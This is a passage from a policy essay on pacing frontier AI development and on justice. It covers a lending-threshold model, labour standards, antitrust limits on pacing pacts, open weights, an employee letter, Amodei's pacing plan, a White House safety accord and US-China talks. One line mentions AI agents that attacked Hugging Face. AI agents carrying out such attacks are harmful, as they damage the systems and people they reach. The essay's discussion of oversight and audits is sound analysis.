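Over many rounds, borrowers either reach 100 per cent or fall below the threshold, where they stay because the model includes no other way for them to improve. With c at 1, k at 10 points and a threshold of 50 per cent, a borrower who starts at 90 per cent almost always reaches the top. One who starts at 60 per cent has a 34 per cent chance of losing access to loans for good. Halving the penalty for late payment while keeping the same threshold cuts that chance to about 12 per cent.

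Zhang and Hosoi compare three policies: changing only the threshold, lowering the penalty for everyone, and lowering it only for the disadvantaged group. They assume that the same effort lowers the penalty twice as much when it goes to one group instead of everyone. In their simulations, the best policy depended on where the groups started and on how much the policymaker valued equality compared with overall results.

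Policymakers who cared more about overall results often did best by helping only the disadvantaged group, because its members had more to gain. Those who cared mainly about equality often did best by changing only the threshold, which narrowed the gap by making the better-off group worse off. Philosophers call the objection to narrowing gaps in this way the levelling-down objection to equality. Zhang and Hosoi prefer to give extra weight to benefits for the worst-off. As printed, their formula for ranking policies also counts any change in a group's average, even a fall, as a benefit, so the rankings are less reliable than the basic mechanism.

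They also tried the model on mortgage applications from Massachusetts in 2021, using records of other mortgages to estimate each applicant's risk of paying late. White applicants had higher predicted chances of paying on time than black applicants. When a late payment hurt borrowers less than a prompt one helped them, both groups eventually did well and the choice of policy hardly mattered. When a late payment hurt them more, greatly reducing the penalty for everyone worked best.

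This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the estimates use only a few facts about each loan, the model reassesses everyone in every round, and the data leave out people who never applied. But real policies can make the changes the model supports. Zhang and Hosoi mention smaller cuts to credit scores after a single late payment, and mortgage forbearance, which lets borrowers postpone payments. They cite evidence that forbearance reduced inequalities during the COVID-19 pandemic. For tenants like Sandy, a government could make eviction less likely after one missed rent payment. It could also add affordable homes, so that fewer people are in danger to begin with.

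### A floor under competition

The two kinds of remedy coincide in labour law. Young describes the usual argument for having the state enforce labour standards, which is that employers who want to treat workers decently then don't have to fear being undersold by less scrupulous ones. Suppose safer conditions add 50 cents to the cost of a shirt on which a factory makes a 20-cent profit. If one factory improves its conditions alone, it must either lose 30 cents on each shirt or raise its price and risk losing the order. If every factory must do the same, buyers can't avoid the cost by switching to another factory.

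Legal minimum standards for factories are a coordination remedy for an injustice, and they can fail for the same reasons as a pact between AI developers. Some poor countries, often on the advice of international economic experts, have created export zones where factories are exempt from ordinary taxes and regulations. With so little tax revenue, their governments struggle to pay for inspectors, and Young says pressure from the International Monetary Fund to cut public spending has weakened these governments further. Poor countries also compete with each other for factories, so standards that solve the problem within one country can leave it unsolved between countries.

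The AI equivalent would be a duty that falls on every developer, such as the independent audits that Illinois's SB 315 (2026) requires. A developer that voluntarily pays for a thorough audit gives up time and money that its rivals keep, but requiring all developers to have one puts none at a disadvantage. A rule that missed some leading developers, though, would leave the others worried about competition from them.

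Audits could also serve justice, since an auditor can look for unfair rejections as well as dangerous capabilities. Whether they do depends on who decides what auditors look for, and on whether people harmed by a system can see the findings and act on them. An audit designed only to prevent catastrophes would do little for an older job applicant rejected by ten employers' hiring models.

A floor can also be too low to change an unequal bargain. In the bargaining game where one group gets 6 and the other 4, a law guaranteeing everyone at least 4 would change nothing. A law against demanding more than 5 would lead both groups to ask for 5. They might keep asking for 5 after the law was repealed, because an equal split holds without enforcement, whereas two developers would not keep complying after their inspectors left.

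The hard part of ending a race is keeping the agreement, whereas an unequal bargain is hard to end because the people who profit from it must be overcome. In practice, a fairer bargain may also need lasting protection. If the favoured group still has more savings, it can hold out for longer, and the old split may return.

### When the leading firms make the pact

A pact to slow down is also an agreement between competitors to produce less. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by an American law firm, explains why this could be illegal. Under the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, courts treat some agreements as unlawful without asking about their effects, including price fixing and agreements whose sole purpose is to restrict output. For other agreements, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. If a court put a pacing pact in the first category,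 the firm thinks even a compelling safety argument probably wouldn't make it lawful.

Existing competition law only partly protects joint research. Firms would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together but set their own timetables. This is the easier part of the remedy, and it leaves out the common delay proposed in the race models. That delay would address the race directly, but agreeing to it could breach competition law.

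The law restricts agreements between competitors for good reason. Two bakers who compete on price face a collective action problem, because both would earn more if they agreed to charge more. The law deliberately stops them from solving it because their customers would pay the higher prices. A pact that made AI safer would benefit the public, but it could also keep prices high and newcomers out.

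*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, makes this accusation against Anthropic's chief executive, arguing that heavy regulation would burden new companies more than established ones. A $20 million annual audit would take 0.04 per cent of revenue from a firm earning $50 billion, but 20 per cent from one earning $100 million. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption from competition law a ruse and argues for structuring safety talks differently.

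A good answer is a government rule instead of a pact between companies. A rule can cover every leading developer and exempt small ones. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly said regulation should reduce the hurdles for young companies that aren't working on the most advanced models. Holland & Knight points out that placing outside evaluators inside each company also requires no agreement between competitors.

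This answers the charge of a cartel better than the charge of entrenchment. Whether a rule entrenches the leaders depends largely on what it limits. If it makes developers stop for checks at a certain level of capability, firms further behind can catch up while the leaders wait. If it limits how fast everyone may improve, the leaders can keep their lead more or less permanently. The first kind of rule seems easier to reconcile with justice, but it also makes the race closer, and closer races are more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race with public capabilities.

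### Spreading capability or spreading its benefits

One response to concentrated power is to let more people build advanced AI, for instance by publishing models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. But this could add teams to the race to build it. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where nobody knows any team's capability, adding a fifth team raises the risk of disaster from 75 to 80 per cent if skill and enmity stay the same.

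AI companies were arguing about openness in the summer of 2026. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic warned that people might misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and called for action against industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The company also said it had never advocated banning models with published weights. Misuse is a separate worry from racing, but both are reasons against spreading the most dangerous capabilities.

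Supporters of openness can answer that most people who download a model will never compete to build the best one, so they don't join the race. In Gan's model of the race, complete openness between labs even slows it, though real labs are often less open.

Governments could also spread the benefits of AI by redistributing money rather than the ability to build it, which would avoid adding developers to the race. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic proposed capital accounts, wage insurance and a larger social safety net, alongside mandatory testing of advanced models. Wage insurance usually tops up the pay of people who lose a job and have to take a lower-paid one.

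Wage insurance removes much of the conflict between the remedies if justice is about income, but less if it is about power. An insured worker has a better fallback when she bargains with an employer, but she still has no say in how much danger developers create. Giving the public seats on a regulator, or the power to block a dangerous project, would address that without creating another developer.

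### Countries with no voice

Limits on AI that a few rich countries agree on can affect everyone else. Slower AI development might delay new medicines, and rules meant to stop dangerous systems from spreading could restrict what other countries may buy or build. People in those countries might accept the risks of faster development if the choice were theirs.

But they would also suffer from a catastrophe, and limits on the most advanced models would mainly restrict the countries whose firms build them. Waiting until every country has an equal say could leave all of them exposed for years. So there is a case for letting the countries with the leading developers restrain those developers first, provided they don't use safety as an excuse to keep others poor.

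The Montreal Protocol suggests a way to reduce this conflict. Developing countries had ten more years to comply with many of its limits, and from 1990 richer members paid into a fund to help these countries replace the restricted chemicals. China and India joined only after the other members had agreed to set up the fund. The timing doesn't prove that the fund persuaded them, but countries have less reason to join an agreement that gives them a poor deal. Redistribution can therefore help coordination succeed, whether or not poorer countries are also owed it.

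### What employees and Amodei asked for in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It initially had 1,134 signatures, including those of chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number soon passed 1,300.

The signers of the frontier lab employees' open letter asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for setting the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that they were asking for the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the problem as being that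 no lab can risk slowing down alone.

The letter coordinated a request across rival companies but set no limits. Its signers had well-placed jobs in the industry and some influence over it, but they did not represent the public. They also didn't ask for anyone's share of the benefits to change. On Young's account, they were still doing part of what their position requires, because they joined with others to change a process they take part in.

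The American government already had some power to restrain developers. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed the full release of one of its own after officials raised concerns about its capabilities. So one country may be able to impose a credible penalty even while the tools for an international agreement are missing.

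Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, offered a more detailed plan in September. He thought AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly as those that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. Pacing, in his sense, means giving safety work time to keep up without stopping progress. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

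His first step is to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's. They would check both how companies train models and the finished models, and report incidents. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. This could meet the monitoring condition, at least for those two companies.

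The second step is for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits. According to Holland & Knight's summary, these might include checkpoints that require a model able to break into computer systems at a certain rate to pass specified safety tests before further development. Developers could also limit computing power or the use of AI to improve AI. The third step is to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments too, with inspections to verify compliance.

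The essay therefore addresses three of the four conditions fairly directly but is weaker on penalties. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors governments place in banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them. A company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. Amodei partly accepts this, since he calls on governments to require other leading developers to match Anthropic's commitment and says regulation would be the most effective way to pace development.

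Amodei's proposal is also weak on representation. He writes that society must have a say in how people use AI and that a slower pace would leave more time for public debate, but his three steps give defined roles only to evaluators, developers and governments. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive proposed slowing it.

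The plan doesn't redistribute anything either. Amodei says coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage or America's lead. That makes the plan easier for the leading firms to accept, but even if it worked, it would leave the unequal bargain between those firms and everyone else much as it was. Anthropic's June proposals would do more to address this inequality, but they are a separate programme that governments would have to adopt.

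Governments did not adopt the slowdown. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The accusation suits China's interests, but it also shows why the order of Amodei's steps matters. If democratic countries set the limits first, China may see joining later as accepting someone else's rules.

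### The accord and the dialogue

At the end of September, Trump signed an accord on what he calls "super intelligence" with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

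The accord coordinates how companies check their systems, not how fast they develop them, so a company could follow it and continue to race. The checks are useful if they catch problems that developers might overlook under competitive pressure, but their value depends on the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. She runs a firm that sells AI assessments, so she has an interest in the answer, but the question is fair. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. With that much money at stake, Accenture may find it hard to deliver bad news.

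The American and Chinese governments also agreed in September to hold a dialogue about AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the dialogue would cover risks and benefits, and that the two sides would set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that the White House expected a meeting by November.

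A channel of this kind can keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. It could help most if the two countries are in something like a stag hunt, but talking by itself neither limits what either side may build nor raises the penalty for cheating. Only the two governments take part, although an AI incident between them could harm people everywhere.

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe want shared limits of this sort, and this one addresses the pressure to remove slow human decisions from weapons. But neither government can easily see whether the other's officers control their weapons or merely approve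 what a machine suggests. Bessent also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, so the agreement did not include sharing the means of building AI.

On 3 December, officials met the six companies to set deadlines under the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the White House's account. By 31 December, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor model safety, and is to announce how it will keep its models from entering other systems unexpectedly. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and by then the companies will also "aim to" have an independent committee of each board review compliance.

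These dates let outsiders see whether a company is late, but the White House's statement mentions no penalty for missing them. It also leaves the main roles to the companies, their auditors and their boards. A board committee works for the company, even if it is independent of the chief executive. It has no seat for people who can't find work because employers share a hiring model, or for people who live in a country with no AI developer.
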